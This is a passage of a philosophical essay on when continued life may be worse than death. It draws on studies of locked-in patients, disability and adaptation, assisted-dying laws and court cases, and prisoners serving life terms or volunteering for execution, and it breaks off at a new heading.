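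Patients who had been locked in for longer were happier. This could be because people adapt, or because unhappy patients die sooner and drop out of the comparison. Following the same people over time helps to separate these explanations. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed patients for six years. Nearly 75% of 39 patients had a stable or improved quality of life, according to a summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. But this group still includes only people who lived long enough to answer twice. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* (Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues, 2019) was even smaller. It found ten people in a national register, and four took part in the second stage, which included interviews.

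In the French survey, at least 47 locked-in patients rated their lives as midway between their worst and best periods or better, although many outsiders consider the condition worse than death. The survey can't establish what proportion of all locked-in patients are happy.

### The disability paradox

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) named this mismatch in *The disability paradox*. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those with moderate or serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

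Some writers have claimed that disabled people are as happy as anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) cites a 2023 review by the philosopher Avram Hiller, who concluded that most studies don't support this. On average, disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than other people do, and people with certain disabilities rate theirs much lower. Hiller also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives.

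Griffith University's *How quality of life changes over time for Australians with disability* states that the disability paradox "didn't hold up" in long-term data, because people with fewer or milder disabilities had better quality of life. But that finding is compatible with many severely disabled people having good lives. The choice of measure also matters. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* used a preference-based measure, which scores a person's health by how people value different health states. Someone who can't walk loses points on such a measure even if they no longer mind, so it can't show whether people are content with lives that others would dread.

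People who have lost the use of their legs may also be content because they have lowered their standards, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies that this reasoning is circular, because we can dismiss disabled people's testimony as distorted only if we already know, from some other source, that their lives are worse than they think. The same suspicion could apply to a preference for death, since a patient who has only ever had poor care may prefer death because she has adjusted to having no better option.

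Adaptation can affect whether death is better than continued life because it changes the value of the years that remain. Suppose that the first year after an accident is worth −20 and each of the next twenty years is worth 5. Someone who expects every year to be like the first will value the future at −420 and prefer death, but its true value is 80. Bruno and colleagues therefore suggested that newly locked-in patients who ask to die should first have time to reach a steady state, which may take up to a year.

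### When people expect to recover

Cassell thought suffering was easier to bear when people expected it to end. If so, people with a temporary disability should be happier than those with the same disability for life. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Happily Hopeless* with patients who had just had surgery to divert their bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Forty-one had been told the operation was reversible, or believed it was, and 30 said it was permanent.

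Over six months, average life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 out of 7 in the permanent group and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the reversible group. The fall could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two trends was statistically significant. Smith and colleagues suggested that people who expect to recover put off adjusting to their condition, or keep comparing it with the life they hope to get back.

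The result may have another explanation. By six months, 13 patients in the reversible group had undergone reversal, and the researchers left out their later scores. The remaining patients were still waiting for a reversal, and the delay itself may have made them less happy. Only 14 of them completed both the first and last surveys. The study is small and concerns a manageable disability rather than agony, but it is a rare direct comparison of temporary and permanent conditions. It gives a reason to doubt that hoping for an end to a condition always makes it less bad while it lasts.

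### Suffering that doesn't fade

Not everyone adapts, and some people expect to adapt more than they do. *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2012) found that people with new disabilities expected their well-being to improve significantly but reported little improvement. A person in this position could therefore choose to go on living because of an overly hopeful forecast.

Experience can also make people less willing to endure a condition. Weyler and Gandjour (2011) described depression to 159 people in Germany. Those with a history of it were more likely to show a maximal endurable time. Perhaps they knew how exhausting a long depression is, while the others underestimated it. Their history might also have made the future look bleaker to them when they answered. Weyler and Gandjour favoured asking patients, rather than the general public, about severe conditions, but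 they used convenience samples and wanted other researchers to confirm the result.

Severe pain may be especially hard to adapt to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three ways in which people adjust to disability: they learn new skills, change their goals and comparisons, and get used to unpleasant experiences. Someone who can no longer walk can learn to use a wheelchair and take up a different sport. But new skills and goals don't stop pain from hurting, so people in pain have to rely much more on getting used to it. The bowel patients in *Happily Hopeless* became more bothered by their symptoms as the months passed, including those whose overall life satisfaction was rising.

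In *To Live or Die*, a study of people aged 100 and over, half of those unwilling to live longer were often or always in pain, compared with 23% of those who were willing. Pain may not be why they were unwilling, since they also rated their general health worse and more often had no friend to confide in. Among Chochinov's cancer patients, the main predictors of the will to live were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and sense of well-being, not pain. But these patients were in palliative care, which focuses heavily on relieving pain, so the result may not apply to people whose pain nobody can relieve.

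If someone will have 21 years of unrelieved pain, each worth −20, the forecast of −420 is correct, and it would be a mistake to tell them that people adapt to nearly anything.

### Whose verdict counts

A person may judge an illness differently before, during and after it. In *Misremembering colostomies*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) compared 95 people living with a colostomy, 100 whose colostomies surgeons had reversed, and 567 members of the public. In a time trade-off, former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as people who had never had one did.

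Smith and colleagues suggested that the former patients were relying on a theory of how bad a colostomy must be, instead of remembering what it was like. If so, the current patients' judgment would deserve more weight. But the former patients could compare having a colostomy with having their health back, and some current patients may have stopped thinking about what they were missing. The two groups' experiences also differed because the former patients had conditions that were, or became, reversible by surgery.

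Someone in the middle of an illness knows best how it feels that day. She has no such advantage in predicting the next ten years, and severe pain may leave her unable to think about them. Years later, she knows what those years contained, but she may remember the pain inaccurately and no longer has to bear it. Before the illness, she may have thought calmly about both the pain and the years that would follow, but she had experienced neither. None of these three views is the obvious one to trust about whether the good years made up for the bad ones, because judging that requires knowledge of both.

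In 1973 a gas explosion killed the father of Dax Cowart, an American, and left Cowart blind, with burns to 75% of his body. According to Queensborough Community College's *Rights, Truth and Consent*, he begged doctors to let him die during 15 months of agonising treatment, and they refused. He was depressed for nearly ten years, according to Bioethics Today's *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)*. He then became a lawyer, married, and said his quality of life was better than most people's, but he still wished the doctors had let him die.

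Even after three good decades, Cowart didn't think they justified the agony he had lived through. Many people will still think his later happiness proves the doctors right. On the additive view, those decades may well have outweighed the burns and the depression, which would make living on better for him than death. Someone who believes in a lexical threshold can take Cowart's verdict at face value, since no number of good years could make up for suffering beyond the threshold.

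Cowart also claimed that doctors had no right to treat him against his wishes, and the law professor Robert Burt disagreed. A person could accept Cowart's claim about rights and still think that death would have been worse for him, just as we can let someone refuse a good job without thinking the refusal wise. His case is therefore strong evidence that a survivor's happiness doesn't imply consent to the treatment that made it possible, but much weaker evidence about whether surviving was better for him than dying.

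### Sufferers who cannot state a preference

Some people have a preference but can't express it. Doctors may mistake a locked-in patient for someone in a coma. *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* reports that diagnosis usually takes from two and a half months to several years, and until then nobody asks the patient anything. A relative makes the diagnosis in 55% of cases and a treating physician in only 23%. The remedy is to find a way for these patients to communicate.

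Infants have no view about death, so premise 1 never applies to them. A fate can still be worse than death for an infant if the rest of its life would contain much more bad than good, but adults have to estimate this, and they have often been too pessimistic about disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the assumption that disabled people are badly off has played a role in denying life-saving treatment to infants with Down syndrome. A child who has never walked doesn't have to get over losing the ability, so imagining becoming paralysed is a poor guide to that child's life. Imagining constant pain is probably a better guide, because pain doesn't depend on a comparison with an earlier life.

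The views people held before developing advanced dementia may no longer fit them. Suppose a woman of sixty says that she would rather die than live without recognising her children. At eighty she doesn't recognise them, but she enjoys her meals and sings along to the radio. If only experience matters, the rest of her life is good for her and her earlier preference was mistaken. If it also matters whether her life goes as she wanted, her earlier view still counts, because she cared about more than how she would feel. An inability to reason or remember was one of the conditions in Lockhart's study, so her view may not have been settled even when she held it. Unlike Lockhart's participants, she can no longer correct her answer. If she were instead frightened and in pain every day, her distress would support her earlier view, and the case for calling her condition worse than death would be much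 stronger.

Animals can't tell us in advance what they would want. An injured dog's cries, appetite and movements are some evidence of how it feels now, but we can't tell from them whether it would accept a month of pain for several good years. Its struggle to stay alive isn't conclusive either, since an animal may struggle by instinct however bad its future is. A vet has to judge how bad the pain is, how long it will last and what will follow.

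The dog also can't know that an operation will be over in an hour, and neither can a baby. Burney could tell herself that her surgeons would finish, but an animal in the same pain wouldn't have that reassurance. It probably also wouldn't go through the two hours of dread she felt beforehand.

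## What the option of dying changes in prolonged illness

Many people with incurable illnesses don't expect to recover, but they may know that they could die before the illness has run its course. This option can limit how long they suffer and make it less risky to wait for an improvement, and knowing about it may make the present easier to bear. Only the first of these benefits requires using the option.

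Most simply, the option of dying limits how much a person has to suffer. The woman in the earlier examples faced ten years of illness, worth −200 in total. If she could die after two years, the total would be −40, and it would get worse only if she chose to go on living.

### Why waiting becomes less risky

In the earlier example with uncertain recovery, the patient had a single, final choice between living on and dying. Most patients can choose again later, which changes the calculation.

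Set the value of death at 0. Living for another month costs s, the badness of that month. There is a chance p that she recovers during the month, and recovery is worth B, the value of the good years that would follow. If she doesn't recover, she can still choose death, which is worth 0. The month is therefore worth

pB + (1 − p) × 0 − s = pB − s

so waiting pays if pB > s, provided the exit remains open.

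Suppose a new treatment will either work within a month or not at all. For a patient deciding whether to wait for it, the month of illness is worth −2, and the twenty healthy years that would follow a recovery are worth 200. If she can still choose to die after the month, waiting is better than dying now when the treatment has more than a 1% chance of working. Now suppose she can't choose to die after the month, so a failed treatment means ten more years of illness, worth −200. If p is the chance that the treatment works, waiting is then worth 200p − 200(1 − p) − 2, which is positive only if p is above 50.5%.

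The option of dying makes waiting safer only if the patient may learn something that would change her mind. If there were no treatment and her small chance of recovery were the same every month, any reason to wait this month would still hold the next. She would never have a reason to use the option, so having it wouldn't make waiting safer.

Nobody can measure s, p and B well enough to decide a real case with the formula. It is most useful for showing which mistakes matter. Someone in despair may be wrongly certain that p is zero, as many people in a suicidal crisis are. She loses 2 if she waits a month by mistake, but 200 if she dies when she would have recovered, and death can't be undone. This is a strong reason to wait whenever the chance of recovery is in doubt. On a lexical-threshold view, though, the formula doesn't apply if the month is unbearable.

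### An exit that is about to close

Some illnesses take away the option of an assisted death. Laws on assisted dying generally require patients to be capable of deciding, and a person with dementia will lose that ability, possibly years before she dies. Suppose she enjoys her life now and another month is worth g to her, but there is a probability q that she loses the ability to decide during that month and then faces years of decline with a badness of L. Waiting the month is better for her than dying now only if g > qL. If the month is worth 5 and the decline has a badness of 200, waiting is worse once the monthly risk exceeds 2.5%.

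On these figures, she has a reason to die during a month she would have enjoyed. If she knew that the option of dying would remain available, she would have no such reason and could live through all her good months first. An option that ends early can therefore shorten the good part of a life as well as prolong the bad part.

The argument depends heavily on L, which is her own forecast. She may be picturing fear and confusion when her life would be more like that of the woman who enjoys her meals and sings along to the radio. If so, L is small or even negative, and she would be giving up good months to avoid something that wouldn't be bad for her.

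An advance request would also remove the reason to die early. A patient would ask now for help to die later, once her illness reached a stage she described. Dutch law allows this for people who then lose the ability to decide, while Belgian law allows it only if they become irreversibly unconscious. But somebody else has to decide when the time has come, perhaps while the patient appears content.

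Physical illness can also take away a person's ability to end their life. Dániel Karsai, a Hungarian human-rights lawyer, had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the body and usually leaves the mind intact. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Dániel Karsai v. Hungary* (2024), he expected to become "imprisoned in his own body". Hungary bans all help with dying, so he argued that he would have to end his life while he was still physically able to, before his illness became unbearable, or lose the chance.

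### Knowing that the exit is there

Michael Nugent, who campaigns for assisted dying, describes the third effect in *UK End of Life Bill* (2026). His wife Anne was dying of cancer, and he writes that her quality of life "soared" once she knew she could end her life if she needed to. In the end, she died naturally.

People often cite figures from Oregon as evidence that many patients have the same experience. Since 1997 the state has allowed adults whom doctors expect to die within six months to get a prescription to end their lives. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) gives the outcomes, as of 23 January 2026, for the 637 people who received a prescription in 2025.

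| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used the prescription and died | 358 | 56% |
| Died of other causes without using it | 100 | 16% |
| Not known whether they used it | 179 | 28% |

Among people whose outcome is known, 22% never use the option of dying. The share among everyone could be as low as 16% or as high as 44%, depending on how many of the people whose outcome is unknown used it.

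These figures show that a substantial minority of patients who obtain a lethal prescription don't use it, but they don't include anyone's reasons. Some of the 100 may have found, like Anne Nugent, that having the option was enough. Others may have died sooner than they expected, become too ill, or changed their minds. Those who did use their prescriptions may also have felt calmer in the weeks before. Counting unused prescriptions is therefore a poor way to measure comfort. It would be better to ask patients how they feel before and after they receive a prescription.

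Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect better. Around 1970 the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer played bursts of loud noise to volunteers. Some had a button that would stop the noise, but the experimenters asked them not to press it unless they had to, and most never did. Afterwards, those with the button persisted longer at unsolvable puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes than people who had heard the same noise without one.

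So an unused exit can do some good. But the benefit was to people's performance after the noise ended, which may not reflect how much they had suffered. In 1981 the psychologist Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on control over pain and other unpleasant events. Most clearly, people who had some control were less anxious beforehand. Control had a much less consistent effect on how much the event itself hurt. If the same is true of illness, the option of dying relieves dread more than pain, which could still greatly help someone who mostly fears what is coming. The comparison is loose, though, because pressing a button does no harm, and the volunteers knew the session would soon end anyway.

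Having the option to die may relieve dread or make waiting safer, but neither effect is a reason to think that lacking the option makes an outcome worse in itself. If the option relieves dread, the person who has it suffers less than the person who is trapped, so their suffering isn't equal. If it makes waiting safer, it improves her prospects, but that advantage is gone if both people end up going through exactly the same thing. To think that two people whose suffering was identical fared differently, one would have to value control over one's own death for its own sake, as many people do.

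### When the option does harm

Having the option of dying can also make a patient's present life worse. The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Against the Right to Die*, first published in 1992, that the option would harm some patients even if everyone who chose death was better off for it. He assumed that patients never choose wrongly in order to set aside the usual worry that they might.

Velleman drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had shown that a negotiator may get a better deal if he has no power to make concessions. His other examples include a night cashier who doesn't want to be able to open the safe, because robbers would then have a reason to threaten him. With a gun to his head, the cashier is right to open it, but he would have been better off if he couldn't. In a milder example, you are absent from a dinner party by default until you are invited, after which you can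 stay away only by refusing.

Velleman thought that ill people are alive by default, and nobody asks them to explain why. Once they have a right to die, others may regard their survival as a choice and expect them to justify it. This would be hardest on people who depend on others for care. Company may be most of what makes their lives worthwhile, and they could lose it if the people around them found their reasons for living unconvincing. A patient could feel this pressure even if her relatives said nothing, because she would assume they had noticed the expense and the strain. She might then be right to choose death, although she would have been best off if nobody had offered it.

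Velleman believed that some people are morally entitled to help in dying. But he doubted that any rule could identify the patients who would benefit from being offered it, so he thought the law should at most permit doctors to offer it, never require them to.

Petersen and Dige (2022), in *Critique of autonomy‐based arguments against legalising assisted dying*, reply that dying people usually have to make such choices anyway, such as whether to accept artificial feeding, and could feel the same pressure to refuse it. Velleman had conceded that the right to refuse treatment can do this kind of harm. He thought we must put up with it because treating people against their will is assault, whereas he didn't believe in a moral right to end one's life. His position is consistent, but the reply weakens it. If dying patients already can't stay alive by default, assisted dying takes less away from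 them than he feared.

The reply is much weaker for a disabled person who needs no life-sustaining treatment and could live for decades. She is alive by default, and a law that made her eligible would give her a choice she had never had to make. Velleman's objection is therefore stronger against laws that include people who aren't dying.

Petersen and Dige also point to data showing that vulnerable groups in Oregon and the Netherlands don't use assisted dying disproportionately. This is good evidence against widespread pressure to die, but it doesn't rule out the harm Velleman described, which also affects people who never use the option. In Oregon, 40% of those who used their prescriptions in 2025 were concerned about being a burden on family, friends or caregivers. That could reflect pressure or their own concern for the people they loved. Symons and Chua's *'Alive by default'* (2020),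 a study of Velleman's argument, called for more research on these burdens.

The third effect of exit can therefore help or harm a patient. Anne Nugent's husband thought that the option transformed her last months, but someone with less supportive relatives might have felt it as an accusation.

### A short prognosis or lasting suffering

Some laws on assisted dying require a short life expectancy. In Oregon, patients must have a terminal illness expected to kill them within six months, but they don't have to be suffering. Other laws require suffering that nothing can remedy. *An autonomy-based approach to assisted suicide* lists the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and Canada among the countries with such laws. It explains that Dutch law justifies a doctor's help by a conflict between the duties to preserve life and to relieve suffering.

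The Dutch law of 2002 requires the doctor to be convinced that the suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improving, and that there is no reasonable alternative. Belgium's law is similar, but if the patient is not likely to die soon, it adds a further medical opinion and a wait of at least a month. Canada at first required that a natural death be "reasonably foreseeable". It dropped this condition in 2021 and now requires an assessment of at least 90 days for patients who don't meet it.

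The two kinds of law can give opposite answers, even for patients who are equally capable of deciding.

| Patient | Six-month rule | Lasting-suffering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three months to live, unbearable suffering | Eligible | Eligible |
| Three months to live, little suffering | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Unbearable suffering, likely to recover within a year | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Unbearable suffering with no remedy, thirty years to live | Not eligible | Eligible |

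Both rules exclude temporary suffering, but they differ on the last patient, who has the most suffering ahead. If the prognosis is right, a patient who qualifies under a six-month rule can avoid at most six months of suffering by choosing to die. The patient with thirty years to live could avoid sixty times as much, but she doesn't qualify because she isn't dying.

### Nicklinson and Karsai

Tony Nicklinson was 51 when a stroke left him able to move only his head and eyes, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Nicklinson and another) v Ministry of Justice* (2014). He spelled out words by blinking. In his evidence he said that for seven years he had found his life "dull, miserable, demeaning, undignified and intolerable", despite the devotion of his family and carers. He asked the High Court to declare that a doctor could lawfully help him to die. The court refused,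 and he died in August 2012.

His widow continued the case with Paul Lamb, who could move only his right hand after a car crash in 1990. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court dismissed their appeal by seven to two. Five of the nine justices held that the court had the authority to declare the ban on assisting suicide incompatible with human rights, but only Lady Hale and Lord Kerr were willing to do so. Lord Mance thought Parliament might be better equipped than judges to weigh the risks and benefits.

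In *Ten years since Supreme Court ruled against assisted dying*, an account of the case by the campaign group My Death, My Decision, Lady Hale describes the two men as "incurably suffering but not terminally ill". A law limited to people expected to die within six months would not have given either man what he was asking for. Lamb lived until 2021, thirty-one years after his crash.

Such a rule would have excluded Karsai for most of his illness, because ALS typically kills in three to five years. Hungarian law allowed dying patients to refuse life-sustaining treatment, but he expected to need none until the very end, if at all. By then he would have spent a long time fully conscious and unable to move. He complained that the law discriminated against him, since patients who depended on such treatment could hasten their deaths by refusing it.

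He lost by six to one, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *No right to assisted dying ruling by ECtHR* (2024). The European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had stayed within the wide discretion states have on assisted dying, and noted that most European states still prohibit it. On his discrimination complaint, the court held that the right to refuse treatment comes from the need for consent, not from any right to help in dying. It also accepted that a state may legalise assisted dying if it has proper safeguards.

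### The defence of a short prognosis

The best defence of a six-month rule is the value of waiting. If doctors are wrong about a patient's suffering, or if she would have changed her mind, she can lose only months if that is all she has left, but someone with thirty years left could lose thirty good years. A long future makes the option of dying more valuable, but it also makes a mistaken death far worse, and many people adapt to conditions they first found intolerable.

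A rule that suffering must be lasting also requires doctors to judge whether it will ever improve. In Karsai's case, the European Court of Human Rights observed that existential suffering is severe and real, but may change and is hard to assess objectively. Hungary argued that assisted dying treats the lives of ill and disabled people as less worthy. The court defended the use of terminal or incurable illness as a criterion, saying it can reflect a balance between a patient's right to decide and the risks of making assisted dying more widely available.

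The other main worry is that people will feel pressure to ask for help to die. Velleman described the harm of having to explain why you haven't asked, and a rule limited to dying people spares most disabled people from that.

A prognosis may be easier to check than a person's suffering, but it is still unreliable. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and member of Parliament, told the House of Commons in 2026 that when he has to judge whether someone has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right". In Oregon, 24 of the 400 people who had an assisted death in 2025 had lived more than six months after receiving their prescription. That 6% probably understates the errors, because it excludes anyone who would have lived past six months but used the prescription sooner.

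If the fear is that people might recover or adapt, a long waiting period would address it better than a permanent exclusion. Canada's 90-day wait seems short, since newly locked-in patients may need a year to reach a steady state. But Nicklinson had held the same view of his life for seven years, and it is hard to argue that he needed more time. Waiting helps less against pressure, which may last as long as the disability. The case for excluding people like him therefore rests mainly on protecting others from pressure, and its strength depends on how common that pressure would be, which nobody has measured well.

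### England and Wales, and Canada, in late 2026

On 11 September 2026 the House of Commons voted 286 to 270 against a bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales for people expected to die within six months (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales*). The bill would have required the approval of two doctors and an expert panel. The Commons had passed an almost identical bill the year before by 23 votes, but that bill ran out of time after members of the House of Lords tabled hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). Opponents of the 2026 bill feared that vulnerable people would come under pressure, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists had raised concerns about people with mental illness. Assisting a suicide in England and Wales remains a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison.

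The Link's *Canada proposes indefinite exclusion for people with mental illnesses seeking MAID* describes a bill that Canada's government introduced on 27 October 2026. The bill would exclude people whose only condition is a mental illness from medical assistance in dying (MAID), but would let people request an assisted death in advance.

The exclusion began in 2021 and was due to last two years, according to Magennis and Carlson's *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion* (2026). Parliament extended it in 2023 and again in 2024, and it is now due to expire on 17 March 2027. Magennis and Carlson, who support wider access, object that the bill would remove the expiry date.

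The value of waiting gives some support to excluding mental illness as grounds for assisted dying. Mental illness can make people certain that they will never recover, and if doctors can't tell who will, some of those who chose to die would otherwise have had many good years. But the exclusion harms people who have been ill for decades despite every treatment, because it makes no exception for them. Advance requests would help people with dementia, who could live through their good months without fear of losing the option to die.

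### Relief that is not death

Palliative care can end a dying person's suffering before death by treating pain, breathlessness, anxiety and other symptoms without trying to cure the disease. In the formula, it lowers s, so a smaller chance of recovery is enough to make waiting worthwhile. If it makes the month good overall, waiting is worthwhile even with no chance of recovery.

*Should assisted dying be legalised?* argues that well-managed pain should never be a reason for assisted dying. It also cites a study of more than 700 patients in which intensive pain treatment changed survival time by less than 10%, so relieving pain doesn't have to shorten life. Petersen and Dige agree that pain is rarely the main problem for terminally ill patients but draw a different conclusion, because people who ask to die mention a loss of dignity more often than pain.

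The Oregon figures fit their view. In 2025, 92% of those who died by assisted dying were enrolled in hospice, which provides palliative care. Only 37% were concerned about pain control, while 89% were concerned about losing their autonomy and 89% about no longer being able to do what made life enjoyable. Good care may explain why so few mentioned pain. But the figures cover only people who chose death, most of them despite receiving hospice care, and leave out everyone for whom palliative care was enough.

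When nothing else relieves a dying patient's symptoms, doctors can use palliative sedation, which lowers her consciousness so that she no longer feels them. Experts told the European Court of Human Rights that palliative care, including sedation, can generally relieve patients in Karsai's condition and let them die peacefully. He didn't dispute that he could have this care, but he rejected it because sedation would take away what remained of his autonomy. The court replied that this preference, though legitimate, didn't oblige Hungary to offer him an alternative.

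If experience is all that matters, deep sedation until death, like Nagel's coma, ends suffering as completely as immediate death would. Karsai cared about more than experience, since he wanted to decide how his life ended. The objection that the law leaves patients trapped fails for those who mainly want the pain to stop, because sedation can stop it.

Palliative care does much less for people who aren't dying. Doctors use continuous sedation in the last days of life, and few people would want to spend thirty years unconscious. Lamb took strong painkillers permanently and was still in pain every day. Nicklinson complained mostly of dullness and indignity, which painkillers don't treat.

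## Life imprisonment and suffering with no end date

A prisoner with no chance of release, like a patient facing thirty years of unrelieved suffering, can expect to remain in that condition until death. But other people put the prisoner there, and they could let him out. Writers on punishment compared life imprisonment with death long before modern laws on assisted dying, because states had to choose between the two as penalties for murder.

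### What Beccaria and Mill disagreed about

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments*, published in 1764, wanted to replace execution with a lifetime of forced labour, which he called perpetual slavery. His argument about duration has three premises:

1. A just punishment is only as severe as it needs to be to deter others.
2. Weak impressions that keep returning affect people more than a violent one that is soon over.
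3. An execution lasts a moment, while a convict at forced labour is an example for as long as he lives.

Beccaria concluded that lifelong servitude deters people better than death. To the objection that it is just as cruel as death, he replied that it would be crueller than any other punishment if all its miserable moments came at once, but they are scattered over a whole life. An onlooker adds these moments up, while the convict is too absorbed in his present misery to think about the future, and habit hardens him. So Beccaria thought that life imprisonment looks worse than it is, and he didn't think it was worse than death for the prisoner.

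In 1868, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, opposed a proposal to abolish the death penalty. In *Speech In Favor of Capital Punishment*, he agreed with Beccaria that a punishment should look worse than it is, because its appearance is what deters people. He thought this was true of execution but not of life imprisonment. He called a lifetime of hard labour a "living tomb", yet said people think it milder than death because no single moment of it is terrifying and it holds nothing unknown. In his view, all punishments that work by lasting a long time are harsher than they seem. Execution, he argued, only hastens death, and a natural death would probably have involved more bodily pain.

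They therefore disagreed about two matters of fact: which punishment frightens onlookers more, and how bad life in prison is for the prisoner. Research on duration neglect gives Mill some support on the first. People who judged a stranger's discomfort from a list of ratings gave very little weight to how long it lasted, whereas Beccaria's onlooker adds up every wretched moment. But those episodes were short, and nobody can overlook the length of a life sentence. Research on disability favours Beccaria on the second, because outsiders often think a lasting condition is worse than the people living with it do. If both findings apply to prison, onlookers give too little weight to the length of a life sentence but overestimate how bad it is to live through, so their impressions are weak evidence of whether it is worse than death.

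Mill also ignored the good years that an execution takes away, and counted only the suffering it adds. He could do this only because he believed that lifelong hard labour removes everything that makes life desirable. Suppose a prisoner has forty years left. If an average year in prison is worth −1 to him, the rest of his life is worth −40 and death would be better. If an average year is worth 1, the total is 40 and death would be much worse. On the additive view, then, the length of a sentence can't by itself make it worse than death, because it only multiplies the value of an average year.

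### Prisoners who ask for execution

Prisoners on death row in the United States can hasten their execution by giving up their appeals. Lawyers call those who do this "volunteers". The Death Penalty Information Center counted 165 of them between 1977 and October 2024, about one in ten of the people executed. There have been others since, including a man whose case is described in the Equal Justice Initiative's *State of Alabama Executes Jeremy Williams* (2026).

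Some prisoners who volunteered for execution gave reasons like Mill's. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution Volunteers*, Terry Dennis, a Nevada prisoner, told a hearing that death was preferable to another 15 to 20 years in prison. Newton Slawson, who had spent eight years on death row in Florida, told a judge that there comes a time when death is "a release, not a punishment".

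Lawyers disagree about how to interpret prisoners' requests to be executed. In *Killing the Willing*, Blume (2005) asked whether a client who volunteers for execution accepts his punishment as just or wants the state's help with suicide. Blume's client Robert South had a brain tumour, severe headaches and daily flashbacks to childhood abuse. South had been on death row for almost ten years and said he was tired. He could probably have exchanged his death sentence for life imprisonment, but he didn't want to go on. Blume thought this choice was suicidal but not irrational.

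Blume found that 88% of the volunteers executed up to 2003 had a history of mental illness or substance abuse. The Death Penalty Information Center's summary of his data lists 14 cases of schizophrenia and at least 23 of depression or bipolar disorder among 93 volunteers, at least 30 of whom had attempted suicide before. White men were 85% of the volunteers but 45% of the people on death row. Conditions on death row do not easily explain this difference, because prisoners of other races endure them too.

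But these figures don't show that mental illness separates volunteers from other prisoners. Blume compared volunteers with people outside prison who had died by suicide, and mental illness is common across death row. Rountree (2015), in *Criminals Get All the Rights*, made a more useful comparison, between 31 volunteers in Texas and 73 similar prisoners there who had gone through at least one round of appeals. She found widespread mental disorder in both groups. Many mentally ill prisoners therefore fight their execution, so illness can only partly explain why others volunteer. It may also be compatible with the explanation that prison is unbearable. In *Give Me Death*, a later essay in Utne Reader, Blume wrote that volunteers are almost always suicidal, but he also thought that the hopelessness, isolation and lost relationships of death row help make them so.

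The reasons the Texas volunteers gave weaken the case for treating their choice as evidence that prison is worse than death. The most common reason, given by 61%, was that execution was the right punishment for what they had done. About half mentioned being in prison, and only 16% complained about the conditions. Someone who believes he deserves to die may not think death would be good for him. The same is true of a patient who wants to die to spare her family the cost of care.

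Most of the volunteers also decided early, and some had asked for execution before they reached death row. Before 1994, 75% of them spent more than four years there. After a court ruling that year made it easier to skip the first appeal, only 27% did. They were mostly predicting what decades in prison would be like, and Rountree points out that people tend to overestimate how long they will feel bad after a loss. But the volunteers were more likely than the comparison group to have been in prison before, so their predictions weren't pure guesswork.

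### The majority who fight

Most prisoners on death row don't choose execution. The Death Penalty Information Center estimates that about one in 730 volunteers for it each year, which is close to the suicide rate on death row. Defence lawyers report that nearly all their clients think about giving up at some point, but that most change their minds, partly because their lawyers encourage them to.

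In December 2024, President Joe Biden commuted the sentences of 37 of the 40 people on federal death row to life without parole. Two of them, Shannon Agofsky and Len Davis, asked the courts to let them keep their death sentences. *Death Is Different* (Quandt, 2025) explains that both were trying to prove their innocence in court and thought a life sentence would hurt their chances. *They were sentenced to death* (Andone) reports that other prisoners and their lawyers saw the decision as a godsend.

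This is good evidence that most people facing execution would rather have life imprisonment, but weaker evidence that they expect a life in prison to be good. Some fear the execution itself, some want to stay alive for their families, and others hope to go free one day. A prisoner who fights for life without parole because he expects to overturn his conviction isn't choosing to spend forty years in a cell.

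### Two requests in Europe

In May 2007 Carmelo Musumeci, a former gangster who had served 17 years of a life sentence in Italy, wrote to President Giorgio Napolitano to ask for a death sentence instead. He wrote that he was tired of dying a little every day and, like Io in *Prometheus Bound*, would rather die just once. Another 310 life prisoners, roughly a quarter of all those in Italy, signed the letter.

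Unlike the American volunteers, the 311 Italian prisoners took no risk, because Italy had no death penalty. Their letter was a protest against life sentences, and many life prisoners joined a hunger strike for the same cause later that year. The letter is strong evidence of despair but poor evidence of what they would have done if the president had agreed. Musumeci had already earned a law degree in prison, and was conditionally released in 2018.

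By 2014, Belgium had detained Frank Van Den Bleeken for about thirty years after a rape and murder. A court had found him not responsible for his actions, so he was in psychiatric detention with no end date rather than serving a life sentence. He considered himself too dangerous to release and asked for a place in a specialist clinic in the Netherlands. When the authorities refused, he asked for euthanasia on the grounds of unbearable mental suffering. The authorities agreed in September 2014, but in January 2015, days before the planned date, his doctors withdrew and the justice minister announced a transfer to a new psychiatric centre in Ghent.

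Van Den Bleeken may well have been right that his suffering would never improve where he was, but that was because he was getting so little treatment there. So his case isn't evidence that indefinite detention with proper care is worse than death.

### The right to hope

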